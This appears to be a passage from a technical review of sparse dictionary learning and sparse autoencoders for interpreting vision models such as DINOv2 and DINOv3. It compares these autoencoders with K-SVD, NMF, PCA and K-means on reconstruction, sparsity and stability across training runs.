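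Blocks also solve the problem only partly. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested them on synthetic data with 128 known features, half of them straight and half curved. On average, the best-matching block recovered 0.77 of a feature's variation, while the best-matching single latent of an ordinary SAE recovered 0.36. Some manifolds still split, almost always between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. On DINOv3 and CLIP, they found most features spread over several blocks.

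*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) uses outlines of labelled objects during training to gather each object's information into one group. A language model that was not told which method had produced each image pair judged that 93.4% of the pairs it saw from the guided groups shared a specific meaning, compared with 67.9% for blocks that had the same labels but lacked GGF's special starting point and adaptive weighting. However, the labels reintroduce a fixed list of object categories, 75 in this case, which open-world discovery is meant to avoid. Some of the benefit still extended to categories that Chang and Krutsylo left out of the guidance.

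### Concept cones

Rocchi and colleagues instead use geometry to compare dictionaries learned with and without labels. Their labelled case is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), a classifier that predicts a score for each concept on a list, then predicts the class from those scores alone. Its weights contain one direction per concept, so they also form a dictionary. Its concept scores, like the codes of an ordinary SAE, are never negative.

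If codes cannot be negative, the vectors that a dictionary can build form a cone:

$$\mathcal{C}_{\mathbf{D}} = \{\boldsymbol{\alpha}^{\top}\mathbf{D} : \boldsymbol{\alpha} \ge 0\}$$

In the worked example, the cone is the quarter of the plane between fabric and snow. On this account, a CBM and an SAE both select a cone in activation space, the CBM by using labels and the SAE by minimising reconstruction error. Rocchi and colleagues expect a good SAE's cone to contain, at least approximately, the directions of a CBM trained on the same activations. They call this the containment hypothesis. They treat the CBM's concepts as ones a sound dictionary should be able to express, not as the truth, since people chose them. The SAE may also contain any number of other concepts.

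The cone account applies to fewer methods than the shared equation does. PCA and block-sparse featurizers allow codes of both signs, so the vectors they can build don't form a cone of this kind. *Structuring Sparsity* rejects non-negative codes within a block because they would reduce a concept's subspace to a cone. The codes also differ in purpose, since a CBM's scores have to predict concepts and classes, but its training doesn't require them to reconstruct the activation.

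Containment is also easy to satisfy. Removing ski trousers from the example leaves the cone unchanged, because $d_3$ lies between the other two atoms. A CBM's direction for ski trousers would therefore lie inside the cone whether or not the SAE had learned that concept. If the opposites of fabric and snow were added, the cone would cover the whole plane and contain every direction. In $p$ dimensions, $p+1$ well-placed atoms are enough for this, and SAEs usually have many more. Rocchi and colleagues therefore also ask that each labelled direction need only a few atoms to rebuild it. Rebuilding the ski trousers direction takes one atom if the dictionary includes that concept and two if it doesn't.

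## Why sparse dictionaries returned to vision research

Researchers used sparse dictionaries to describe photographs long before they used them to describe the inside of a neural network. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field published a method for learning a sparse code from natural images in *Nature*. They searched for a set of atoms that could rebuild any small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of a few atoms. Most of the atoms they found were short edges, each with its own position and orientation. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, respond to similar patterns, so the result suggested that the brain might also use a sparse code. Their 1997 follow-up paper used an overcomplete dictionary.

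### Dictionaries of pixels

Learning such a dictionary was slow, and much of the later work went into faster algorithms. Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein introduced K-SVD, a widely used algorithm, in 2006. Like other classical algorithms, it alternates between coding the patches, for example by matching pursuit, and updating the dictionary. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes how K-SVD updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it collects the patches whose codes use that atom, subtracts what the other atoms contribute, and replaces the atom with the direction that best fits the remainder. Each update depends on the one before it, and every round goes through all the data.

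Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, removed the need to go through all the data at each round. Their algorithm reads a small batch of patches, computes a code $z$ for each patch $x$ with the dictionary it has so far, and adds the results to two running totals:

$$\mathbf{P} \leftarrow \mathbf{P} + z z^{\top}, \qquad \mathbf{Q} \leftarrow \mathbf{Q} + x z^{\top}$$

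$\mathbf{P}$ records which atoms occur together and how strongly, and $\mathbf{Q}$ records what the patches looked like when each atom was in use. The algorithm can update the dictionary from these two matrices alone, so it can discard the patches, and its memory use doesn't grow with their number. Mairal and colleagues trained dictionaries on a million patches using a single processor core. The online version reached any given accuracy sooner than the version that used the whole dataset at each step. Mairal and colleagues also adapted the algorithm to NMF.

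Sparse autoencoders are more than a decade old. *Position* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) cites papers from 2011 and 2014 in which sparse autoencoders trained directly on images learned features such as edges. The L1 penalty and the TopK rule both appear in those papers, so both predate the recent revival.

In the 2000s, researchers used learned dictionaries to remove noise from photographs, fill in missing regions and classify images. Dictionary learning stopped being central to image recognition after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet recognition contest with a deep convolutional network. Training adjusts all the layers of such a network together to reduce classification errors, whereas a standard pixel dictionary is trained only to reconstruct image patches. The winning network's first layer learned oriented edges during this training, which left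 little reason to learn them separately with a dictionary. Researchers continued to use dictionary learning for signal processing.

### From pixels to activations

When dictionaries returned to vision research, they described a trained network's activations instead of pixels. Vision researchers had made this change before they adopted SAEs. ACE clustered activations in 2019 and CRAFT factorised them in 2022, and both built a small dictionary for each class.

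The purpose of learning a dictionary also changed. Someone who removes noise from a photograph wants an accurate reconstruction. People studying a vision model already have the activations, so an accurate reconstruction matters to them only if it leads to atoms that mean something. A pixel atom is a small picture that can be checked by looking at it, but an atom for the base-size DINOv2 model is a list of 768 numbers, and people have to work out its meaning from the images that activate it.

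Language researchers also began applying dictionary learning to learned representations. Olshausen co-wrote papers that did this for word embeddings in 2019 and transformers in 2021, both of which *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) cites. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published online in 2024, the transformer dictionary was not overcomplete. In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, gave a reason to want more atoms than dimensions. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) presents recovering superposed concepts as the sparse dictionary learning problem that Olshausen and Field posed in 1997. In 2023, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. trained SAEs on language models and reported latents with short, clear meanings, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers.

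Vision researchers took up SAEs gradually. In 2023, Fel and colleagues listed them as one of four kinds of dictionary learning and showed an example for the class "rabbit". But their quantitative comparison covered only PCA, K-means and NMF, and they recommended NMF as the best compromise. *Discover-then-Name* followed in 2024 with an SAE for CLIP. It notes that SAEs are "certainly not the only option", but explains the choice by citing results on language models, which suggested that SAEs might suit the task. Klotz and colleagues also describe vision SAEs as a transfer of methodology from language.

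By 2025 Fel had moved from NMF to SAEs. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five vision models, including DINOv2, and proposed the archetypal variant to make them more repeatable. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv3 the same year. The 2023 comparison covered three image classifiers and ten ImageNet classes, one class at a time, while the 2025 papers trained SAEs on all of ImageNet at once.

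### The case for one large sparse dictionary

Sparse dictionaries returned partly because foundation models such as DINOv2 learn without class labels, so they offer no classes by which to organise a search. Missing labels cannot be the whole explanation, because several of the models in *Archetypal SAE* are ordinary classifiers. Researchers could also apply CRAFT without a classifier to select the images. They could collect pictures of shovels by hand, pass them through DINOv2 and factorise the activations, and would need a class score only to rank the concepts by importance. Beattie and colleagues offer a better argument, which is that scientists want to know what a model has learned beyond the categories they already have. A search by class would be too narrow for that even if the model had classes.

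Plain NMF cannot take the negative values in transformer activations, so researchers cannot move CRAFT from a ResNet50 to DINOv2 without changing it. Two variants of NMF do allow negative activations, and Fel and colleagues used both on DINOv2. Semi-NMF requires only the codes to be non-negative, and Convex-NMF adds the requirement that each atom be a weighted average of activations. K-means, PCA and K-SVD also accept negative values, so the restriction explains why researchers moved away from NMF but not why they chose SAEs to replace it.

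Superposition is a more general argument, since it requires an overcomplete dictionary. That excludes PCA, but it isn't a reason to prefer autoencoders over other ways of learning a large dictionary. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), sparse coding is the method that matches the linear representation hypothesis, and an SAE is a fast approximation to sparse coding. Older concept methods such as CRAFT were already overcomplete in one sense, because their per-class dictionaries together usually contain more atoms than the activation has dimensions, as Fel and colleagues noted in 2023. However, each class had its own factorisation, so atoms from different classes were never fitted jointly to the same activation.

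A single dictionary for all images avoids rediscovering the same concept in every class, and several tasks can share it, as in *Discover-then-Name*. Such a dictionary has to be large, which makes sparsity important. If CRAFT describes a crop with ten concepts, a reader can examine all ten even if none has a weight of zero. But with 16,384 atoms, a code with thousands of non-zero entries would be no easier to read than the activation it came from.

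Together, these reasons make a good case for a large dictionary, learned without labels, that represents each activation with a few atoms. K-SVD and online dictionary learning both produce such dictionaries. Only the claim that autoencoders train on far more data would favour them over these methods.

### What the autoencoder added

Fel and colleagues overstate the case when they write that K-means, PCA and NMF typically do not rely on backpropagation and lack built-in batch learning, which makes SAEs appealing for large-scale use. Mairal and colleagues had batch learning for both NMF and sparse coding in 2009. Others had already trained dictionaries by stochastic gradient descent, which Mairal and colleagues found performed about as well as their own method when they tuned its step size carefully. K-means has had a small-batch version since 2010.

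Experiments in the vision papers also show that the older methods can handle large datasets. Fel and colleagues ran K-means on their entire dataset to obtain 32,000 centres, from which the archetypal SAE builds its atoms. They also trained Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF by gradient descent. Beattie and colleagues fitted K-means and PCA to ImageNet activations.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true, because nobody in 2009 worked with this much data.

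| Experiment | What each vector describes | Numbers per vector | Atoms | Training vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mairal and colleagues | the pixels of a patch | 64 to 432 | 256 to 1,024 | 1 million |
| Valentin and colleagues, on DINOv2 | a whole image | 384 or 768 | 4,096 | about 1.3 million |
| Fel and colleagues, on DINOv2 | one patch of an image | 768 | 3,840 by default | over 250 million |
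| Beattie and colleagues, on DINOv3 | one patch of an image | 1,024 | 16,384 | 100 million |

At these sizes, the main difficulty in online dictionary learning is the computation needed to find a good sparse code for every patch. Memory would not be a problem, since with 16,384 atoms the larger of the two running totals would hold about 270 million numbers, or roughly one gigabyte.

Valentin and colleagues tested whether K-SVD could be made faster. They computed the inner products between all pairs of atoms, and between atoms and activations, in advance, so each step of matching pursuit only had to find the largest score and do a subtraction. They also updated many atoms in parallel and processed activations in batches of 65,536. With 4,096 atoms, their version took about eight minutes to learn from 2.6 million activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B. They estimate that the ordinary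 algorithm would have taken more than 30 days.

The resulting dictionaries were about as good as those of SAEs on most of the language benchmark's measures, but did worse on automatic interpretability. On DINOv2 the two methods were again close, with K-SVD slightly ahead on reconstruction and the SAE ahead at identifying a class from a single latent. Valentin and colleagues conclude that SAEs find strong solutions, since a very different algorithm did no better overall. Their result also shows that such solutions can be found without an autoencoder.

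But their image test used only one vector per picture, which gave them about 200 times less data than Fel and colleagues used in a single pass. With 16,384 atoms, 20 of them active, a batch reportedly took 17 seconds on a 128-processor machine. At that rate, a rough estimate is 18 hours for one pass through 250 million patches and more than five weeks for the 50 passes that Fel and colleagues made. One pass is therefore feasible, and it might be enough, since Valentin and colleagues saw no further gain from more data in their language experiments. None of these papers tests K-SVD on patches at that scale, so its quality there is unknown.

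An SAE also adds a one-step encoder, which *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes as trading precision for speed. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) concludes that simple SAEs cannot recover the best codes, and cites evidence that a more complex encoder improves both recovery and interpretability. The one-step encoder's speed may matter less than it once did, because the matching pursuit in *DB-KSVD* typically takes under a millisecond per activation.

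It is therefore hard to attribute the gains that vision papers report over older methods to the autoencoder. Beattie and colleagues compare SAEs with K-means, which allows one active atom, and with PCA, which cannot be overcomplete. Fel and colleagues make a fairer comparison by including two NMF variants with a sparsity penalty. Neither team includes K-SVD or online dictionary learning. An SAE's advantage over K-means could come entirely from allowing several atoms per activation, which a classical sparse dictionary also does.

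The remaining advantage of SAEs is mostly convenience. An SAE runs on the hardware and software that researchers already use for deep networks, and changing its loss function can take only a few lines of code. Valentin and colleagues added the Matryoshka structure to K-SVD, but they acknowledge that their algorithm is more complex and harder to implement. The ease of trying out SAEs probably helps explain why so many variants appeared within a few years.

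### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs on different grounds in a position paper they wrote after two large evaluations on language models disappointed many researchers.

In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they trained one classifier on the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B and another on the codes of an SAE. The SAE classifier did not outperform the one trained on activations, even when training examples were scarce, unevenly divided between the two answers or wrongly labelled. In the second, Wu and colleagues (2025) generated texts for 500 concepts and tested how well different methods could detect each concept. Four simpler methods beat the SAE, including logistic regression and asking a language model. The team also tried to steer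 a model towards a concept by increasing the matching latent, but prompting and fine-tuning both worked better. In response to this research, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAEs lower priority.

Peng and colleagues point out that the researcher supplies the concept in all of these tasks. A reconstruction contains no information about basketball players that the original activation lacked, so there is little reason to expect a better detector from it. A sparse code could still have been easier to learn from few examples, but the scarce-data test showed no such benefit. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs do have an advantage in tasks where the concept itself is the answer, because they reduce an unmanageable number of possible concepts to a finite list.

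Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on news headlines. The team trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. These descriptions served as hypotheses, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than selecting entries of the embeddings directly, prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful. In another example, Lindsey and colleagues studied a language model that had just written a line ending in "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the next line, which suggested that it plans its rhymes ahead. Interventions on the model supported this.

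An unreliable latent is less of a problem in discovery than in detection. A latent for protest headlines that misses half of them is a poor detector, but it can still lead a researcher to the hypothesis that protest is linked to engagement. The researcher can then label the headlines for protest directly and test that link without using the latent again. This only works for concepts that the SAE has isolated. If the relevant concept is missing from its dictionary, the researcher has no hypothesis to test and will not know that anything is missing.

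The argument is also harder to apply to images. Peng and colleagues define a concept by its description in natural language, and their check depends on labelling data from that description. Rocchi and colleagues note that language researchers can often link a latent to words, but vision researchers have no such direct route, and people still have to assign the meanings. For a butterfly trait that has no name, someone would have to write a description precise enough to label new specimens.

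The position paper also uses "unknown" in a modest sense, for any concept, however familiar, that the researcher could not have specified as the answer beforehand. Surprise counts as unknown if nobody had realised that it predicts clicks, and ski trousers would count for the moon photograph. Beattie and colleagues have the more ambitious aim of finding factors that nobody has named, and the headline study is only indirect evidence that SAEs can do that.

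The distinction also does not show that SAEs are better at discovery than other sparse dictionaries. Peng and colleagues use "SAE" for a family of closely related sparse coding methods, and they note that Lindsey and colleagues used one that differs slightly from a standard SAE. The headline study's baselines did not include K-SVD. Its results support learning a large list of concepts first and selecting from it later, which a classical dictionary would also allow.

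Peng and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that the most important problems, such as steering language models, involve known concepts, so success at discovery would not justify more work on SAEs. They reply that many fields, including medicine and the social sciences, have questions that require discovery. The second is that the division between known and unknown concepts is too neat. They largely accept this, and cite newer work in which SAEs do well with known concepts. Arad and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs are good for steering if one selects the right latents, and Cywiński and Deja (2025) used them to remove chosen concepts from image-generating diffusion models. Part of the disappointing steering result may therefore be due to poor selection of latents rather than a fixed limit of SAEs.

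## Reconstruction, sparsity and repeatability compared with clustering and factorisation

Researchers can measure three properties of a dictionary without interpreting its atoms: how accurately it reconstructs activations, how many atoms it needs per activation, and whether a second training run yields the same atoms. None of these shows that an atom represents something recognisable. They still matter for discovery, because a pattern that appears in one run but not the next may be an accident of training.

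Reconstruction error compares each rebuilt activation $\hat a_i$ with the original $a_i$. To put different models on one scale, researchers often divide it by the error of a trivial guess, which is to answer with the mean activation $\bar a$ every time:

$$\text{normalised error} = \frac{\sum_i \|a_i-\hat a_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|a_i-\bar a\|^2} = 1-R^2$$

An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 is no better than predicting the mean. Some papers instead report $R^2$, the share of variance the dictionary explains. Papers report sparsity as either the average L0 over many activations or the share of zeros in the codes.

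Stability is harder to define because the order of atoms in a dictionary is arbitrary. One first has to pair the atoms $d_i$ of one run with the atoms $d'_j$ of another. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total cosine similarity, and stability is the average over the $c$ pairs:

$$\text{stability}(\mathbf{D},\mathbf{D}') = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos\!\left(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

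Suppose one run learns the fabric and snow atoms of the worked example, and another run learns snow and ski trousers. Snow pairs with snow at a cosine of 1, so fabric pairs with ski trousers at 0.6. The stability is 0.8, even though the runs share only one concept.

### PCA, K-means and NMF on single classes

In 2023, Fel and colleagues compared the three older methods on ten ImageNet classes, using the second-to-last layer of three classifiers. They used 16,000 images per class (presumably crops, since an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 photographs). To test repeatability, they refitted each method on different subsets of 1,000 images, matched the resulting concepts and reported the distance between the matches, so a lower score means the method is more repeatable.

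| Measure | Classifier | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | ResNet50 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Relative error | EfficientNetV2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Relative error | MobileNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Share of zeros in codes | ResNet50 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Share of zeros in codes | EfficientNetV2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Share of zeros in codes | MobileNetV2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
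| Instability | ResNet50 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Instability | EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Instability | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

PCA had the lowest error, as it must in theory, but its concepts changed most between subsets. One likely reason is that when two directions account for similar amounts of variation, a small change in the data can rotate both. NMF's error was only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than PCA's, and its concepts were far more repeatable, which is largely why Fel and colleagues recommended it.

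NMF's codes, however, were not very sparse. K-means uses one concept per image, so its 0.95 share of zeros implies 20 concepts per class. On ResNet50, NMF therefore used about 11 of its 20 concepts for a typical image. K-means and NMF may also have low instability partly because the activations are non-negative and all come from one class. Any two concept vectors are therefore likely to point in broadly similar directions, so even a poor match would score well. PCA does not benefit in this way because its components are perpendicular.

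### Sparse autoencoders against two kinds of NMF

*Archetypal SAE* moved the comparison from single classes to all of ImageNet and added SAEs. Fel and colleagues worked with DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on images paired with text) and three classifiers, a vision transformer, ConvNeXt and ResNet50. To compare reconstruction and stability, they trained three types of SAE on each model except ResNet50: the original ReLU design with an L1 penalty, TopK and JumpReLU. The baselines were Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF, the variants of NMF that accept negative activations. They excluded PCA because its codes aren't sparse, and K-means because its sparsity is fixed.

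At equal sparsity, the SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than either kind of NMF. They were also much less repeatable, even though the four runs of each method differed only in the random seed. Fel and colleagues saw a similar trend when they changed 5% or 10% of the data. The table shows their results for DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms and codes that are 90% zeros. It includes the relaxed archetypal SAE, their remedy for the low repeatability.

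| Method | $R^2$ | Stability | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 0.839 | 0.710 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 0.895 | 0.542 | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.899 | 0.539 | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.674 | 0.925 | 5.4 |
| Convex-NMF | 0.555 | 0.933 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.893 | 0.927 | 5.9 |

The stable rank is roughly the number of dimensions over which the atoms spread. Its inverse is the share of the atoms' total squared length along their strongest direction. That share is under 1% for TopK, but between 15% and 19% for the two kinds of NMF and the archetypal SAE. Fel and colleagues treat a low stable rank as a sign of structure, which it may be, but it also means the atoms in the more stable dictionaries have more in common with one another to begin with.

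Semi-NMF explained only 67% of the variation, which must be due to how Fel and colleagues trained it, by gradient descent with an L1 penalty, rather than to what such a dictionary can express. Semi-NMF only requires codes to be non-negative. All the SAEs in this study meet that requirement, so (apart from the offset $b$) any solution an SAE finds is also a valid Semi-NMF solution with the same sparsity. A perfectly optimised Semi-NMF therefore could not have a larger error on its training data. The Convex-NMF result supports this explanation. Convex-NMF restricts atoms to weighted averages of activations, much as the archetypal SAE does, yet it reached an $R^2$ of only 0.555, compared with 0.893 for the archetypal SAE.

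The experiment is good evidence that SAEs are easier to train well at this scale, but weak evidence against classical sparse dictionaries themselves. This is especially so because Valentin and colleagues found that K-SVD reconstructed DINOv2 activations slightly better than an SAE.

### What a stability of one half means

TopK's average stability on DINOv2 was 0.54. Fel and colleagues suggest, "as a first approximation", that half the concepts survive a rerun and new, unrelated ones replace the rest. But the same average could equally arise if every atom had a match in the rerun with a similarity of 0.54, in which case every concept would have shifted without any being lost outright.

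In the study, the best-matched pair of TopK atoms had a cosine of 0.993, so at least one atom recurred almost unchanged. But the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had a best match of only 0.58 in another, and Fel and colleagues count it as having no counterpart. Neither figure shows how the other atoms are distributed.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of SAE three times each on CLIP, DINOv2 and two language models, and measured how closely each atom matched its partners in the other runs. On CLIP, about 4,000 of a ReLU SAE's 12,288 atoms, or a third, had an average cosine above 0.7. Many of the remaining atoms matched poorly, and some TopK atoms that Choi and colleagues picked out as inconsistent were paired with atoms that responded to unrelated images. They report similar trends on DINOv2.

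This favours something close to Fel and colleagues' reading that part of the dictionary recurs and a large part does not. The exact proportion depends on the threshold, and 0.7 is only a convention. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the same threshold and reports both the fraction of atoms above it and the average, which is more informative than either number alone. It also gives a stricter count, which requires two latents to match in their encoder weights as well as their atoms.

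*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2 with SAEs trained on a copy of GPT-2 whose weights are random. Over a wide range of thresholds, a large subset of atoms recurred across runs for the trained model, while the stable share collapsed for the random one. The atoms that recur therefore seem to depend on something the model has learned. The paper also warns that plausible explanations can arise for features that do not recur, so a persuasive set of top images does not show that a vision feature would recur in a second run.

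Matched atoms may still respond to the same inputs with different strengths. Choi and colleagues also measured the correlation between the codes of paired latents. Their published gains imply that, across all four models, the six SAEs averaged about 0.71 for atom similarity but only 0.57 for code correlation. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues allows for such a gap.

### Atoms built from real activations

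Fel and colleagues attribute the instability of SAEs to their atoms being free to point anywhere in activation space. In each training step, the change to the dictionary depends partly on the data and partly on the current dictionary, which still depends on the random initialisation. To address this, they propose the archetypal SAE, which restricts atoms to the convex hull of the data, the set of all weighted averages of real activations with non-negative weights that sum to one.

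With hundreds of millions of patches, averaging over all of them is impractical, so the 32,000 K-means centres stand in for them as the rows of a fixed matrix $\mathbf{C}$, and the SAE learns the weights $\mathbf{W}$. Because the centres are themselves averages, they lie inside the data and miss its extremes. The relaxed version therefore adds a small correction $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}$, whose size a parameter $\delta$ limits:

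$$\mathbf{D} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{C} + \boldsymbol{\Lambda}, \qquad \mathbf{W}\ge 0,\quad \mathbf{W}\mathbf{1}=\mathbf{1},\quad \|\boldsymbol{\Lambda}\|^2\le\delta$$

On DINOv2, this raised the stability of a TopK SAE from 0.542 to 0.927 and lowered $R^2$ by only 0.002. It also brought the atoms nearer to real activations, raising the average cosine between an atom and its closest activation from 0.45 to 0.94. Among 16,000 atoms from such an SAE, Fel and colleagues found one for the shadows of dogs, one for the edges of petals, and one that responded to barbers but not to their customers.

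The method has three drawbacks. K-means has to process the whole dataset before training starts. With 3,840 atoms, $\mathbf{W}$ contains about 123 million numbers, compared with 3 million for a free dictionary. And if every patch that shows fabric also shows some background, every weighted average of those patches contains background too, and only the small correction can remove it.

Fel and colleagues support the constraint with a theorem that bounds the distance between two archetypal dictionaries. Even when both come from identical data, the bound is so large that any two dictionaries in the hull satisfy it. The theorem therefore proves very little, and the case for the method rests on experiments.

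They introduced two benchmarks for this purpose. The plausibility benchmark uses the final layer of a classifier, which contains one direction $v_i$ for each of its $m$ classes. For each class it finds the atom most aligned with that direction, then averages:

$$\text{plausibility} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\,\langle v_i, d_j\rangle$$

With about 32,000 atoms, the TopK SAE scored 0.17 on ConvNeXt, 0.31 on ResNet50 and 0.29 on the vision transformer. The best archetypal versions, all at the loosest setting ($\delta=1$), scored 0.56, 0.62 and 0.50. With 512 atoms on ConvNeXt, however, that setting did worse than the ordinary SAE (0.12 against 0.17). Late layers of a classifier pull images of one class together, so K-means centres probably lie near the class directions before the SAE learns anything. The benchmark does not score the centres on their own, so it is unclear how much the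 archetypal training adds.

For the other benchmark, Fel and colleagues generated pictures of objects such as gems, birds and playing cards, and combined them into collages of four different objects. Each of the twelve datasets had between 9 and 20 objects, with 2,000 collages for training and 2,000 for testing. They gave every method as many atoms as there were objects, then measured how accurately the best single latent, with the best threshold, detected whether a given object was in a collage. On DINOv2, accuracy was 77% for K-means, 81% for TopK, 83% for Semi-NMF and 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE.

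A latent that never responds would still score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of objects, because it is right whenever the object is absent. K-means may therefore have learned almost nothing useful here, and the archetypal SAE's lead is larger than it looks. Ordinary SAEs did no better than Semi-NMF. The test also differs greatly from ordinary use, since nobody knows the number of concepts in ImageNet, and a dictionary of 20 atoms is not overcomplete.

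### A shared starting point

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) argues that the gain in stability has little to do with the convex hull. In the public implementation, $\mathbf{W}$ starts as the identity matrix, so each atom starts as one of the K-means centres. Every run uses the same centres, so all runs begin with identical dictionaries, whereas ordinary SAEs begin with unrelated random ones. The final dictionaries may agree only because they started out the same.

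They tested this with Fel and colleagues' published demonstration code, which uses DINOv2 patches from pictures of rabbits. The distance below is one minus the stability.

| Condition | Distance between runs | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| TopK SAE, started from the K-means centres | 0.068 | 0.570 |

An ordinary SAE initialised from the centres was more repeatable than the archetypal SAE and reconstructed the activations better. Removing the convex-hull constraint from the archetypal SAE gave the same figures, as expected, because this turns it into an ordinary SAE with the same initialisation.

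Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs from different random starts on the language model Pythia-160M and compared them throughout training. The distance between two archetypal runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35, while two ordinary TopK runs reached 0.17. The archetypal constraint is meant to make runs converge, but here it slowed their convergence.

Brzozowski and Chung also question the use of cosine similarity on activations that have a large common mean. Vectors that share a large component have similar directions whatever else they encode. The K-means centres of DINOv2 activations had an average pairwise cosine of 0.30 before the mean was subtracted and about zero afterwards. *Archetypal SAE* states that the data were standardised, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. Its absence there doesn't show whether the published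 experiments included it. The low stable rank of the archetypal dictionary would be consistent with a common component, although one that produced an average cosine of 0.30 could not by itself produce a stability of 0.93.

The rebuttal's vision test covers only one class and one group of settings, and the ordinary SAE's $R^2$ of 0.57 is far below the 0.90 of the original study, so it did not reproduce the conditions of the main claim. Its test that follows separate random starts through training used only text. Still, the objection about the starting point applies to any comparison in which only one side begins from a fixed dictionary, and the original study does not answer it. Fixing the starting point is enough for someone who just wants the same list of concepts every time, but treating the recurrence of the barber atom as evidence that DINOv2 has a barber concept requires runs with different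 starting points.

It is also uncertain which ordinary SAE is most repeatable. Fel and colleagues found the L1 version more stable than TopK. Brzozowski and Chung point out that two studies of language models contradict each other on this, possibly because their SAEs had different numbers of latents that never respond.

Other remedies change the encoder without constraining the atoms. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) ties each latent's encoder weights to its atom, which improved stability on the language model Gemma 2 2B. ConSDL, a method from Choi and colleagues, removes the encoder. Like classical dictionary learning, it finds each activation's code by solving a small optimisation problem, then updates the atoms. Its atoms had an average stability of 0.84 across the four models, 17.6% above the average of the six SAEs but only 1.9% above the best of them. The gain in the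 codes was larger, at 13.3% over the best SAE. On CLIP, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 atoms passed the 0.7 threshold, more than twice as many as for the ReLU SAE.

This result partly fills the gap left by the vision papers that never tried a classical sparse dictionary. It suggests that the one-step encoder that makes SAEs fast also makes them less repeatable. However, ConSDL takes more computation. Choi and colleagues also did not include K-means or NMF, so it isn't known whether their dictionaries are as repeatable as those from the older methods.

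A control experiment by Choi and colleagues shows how duplicate atoms can inflate stability. Without its penalty on similar atoms, ConSDL had a stability of 0.85 on CLIP, compared with 0.78 for the full method, but 5,564 of its atoms were near-copies of others. Its stability fell when they removed the copies. A stability figure should therefore come with a count of duplicates. For the archetypal SAE, Fel and colleagues report only that the most similar pair of atoms had a cosine of 0.973, not how many near-copies there were.

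### No advantage in reconstruction on DINOv3

Stevens, Beattie and colleagues reached a different conclusion about reconstruction in their study of DINOv3. They fitted K-means, PCA, a ReLU SAE and a Matryoshka SAE to the model's ImageNet activations and measured the error on held-out images.

| Method | L0 | Normalised error | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1 | 0.619 | 0.381 |
| PCA | 256 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
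| ReLU SAE | 64.1 | 0.460 | 0.540 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 6.5 | 0.702 | 0.298 |

Every row in the table has a different L0, so it isn't possible to rank the methods from it, except that K-means beat the Matryoshka SAE with fewer active atoms. But Stevens and colleagues also varied the number of PCA components from 1 to 1,024 and tried a range of sparsity penalties for the SAEs. They report that neither SAE improved on the classical baselines across these settings.

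The disagreement with *Archetypal SAE* is smaller than it seems, because the two studies used different baselines. SAEs can beat Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF and still fail to beat PCA and K-means. PCA is especially hard to beat on reconstruction error. An SAE can use a different set of 64 atoms for each patch, which should lower its error, but a one-step encoder and an L1 penalty may prevent it from fully benefiting. L0 also has a different meaning for PCA, which uses the same 256 directions for every patch, so a reader would have to interpret all of them each time.

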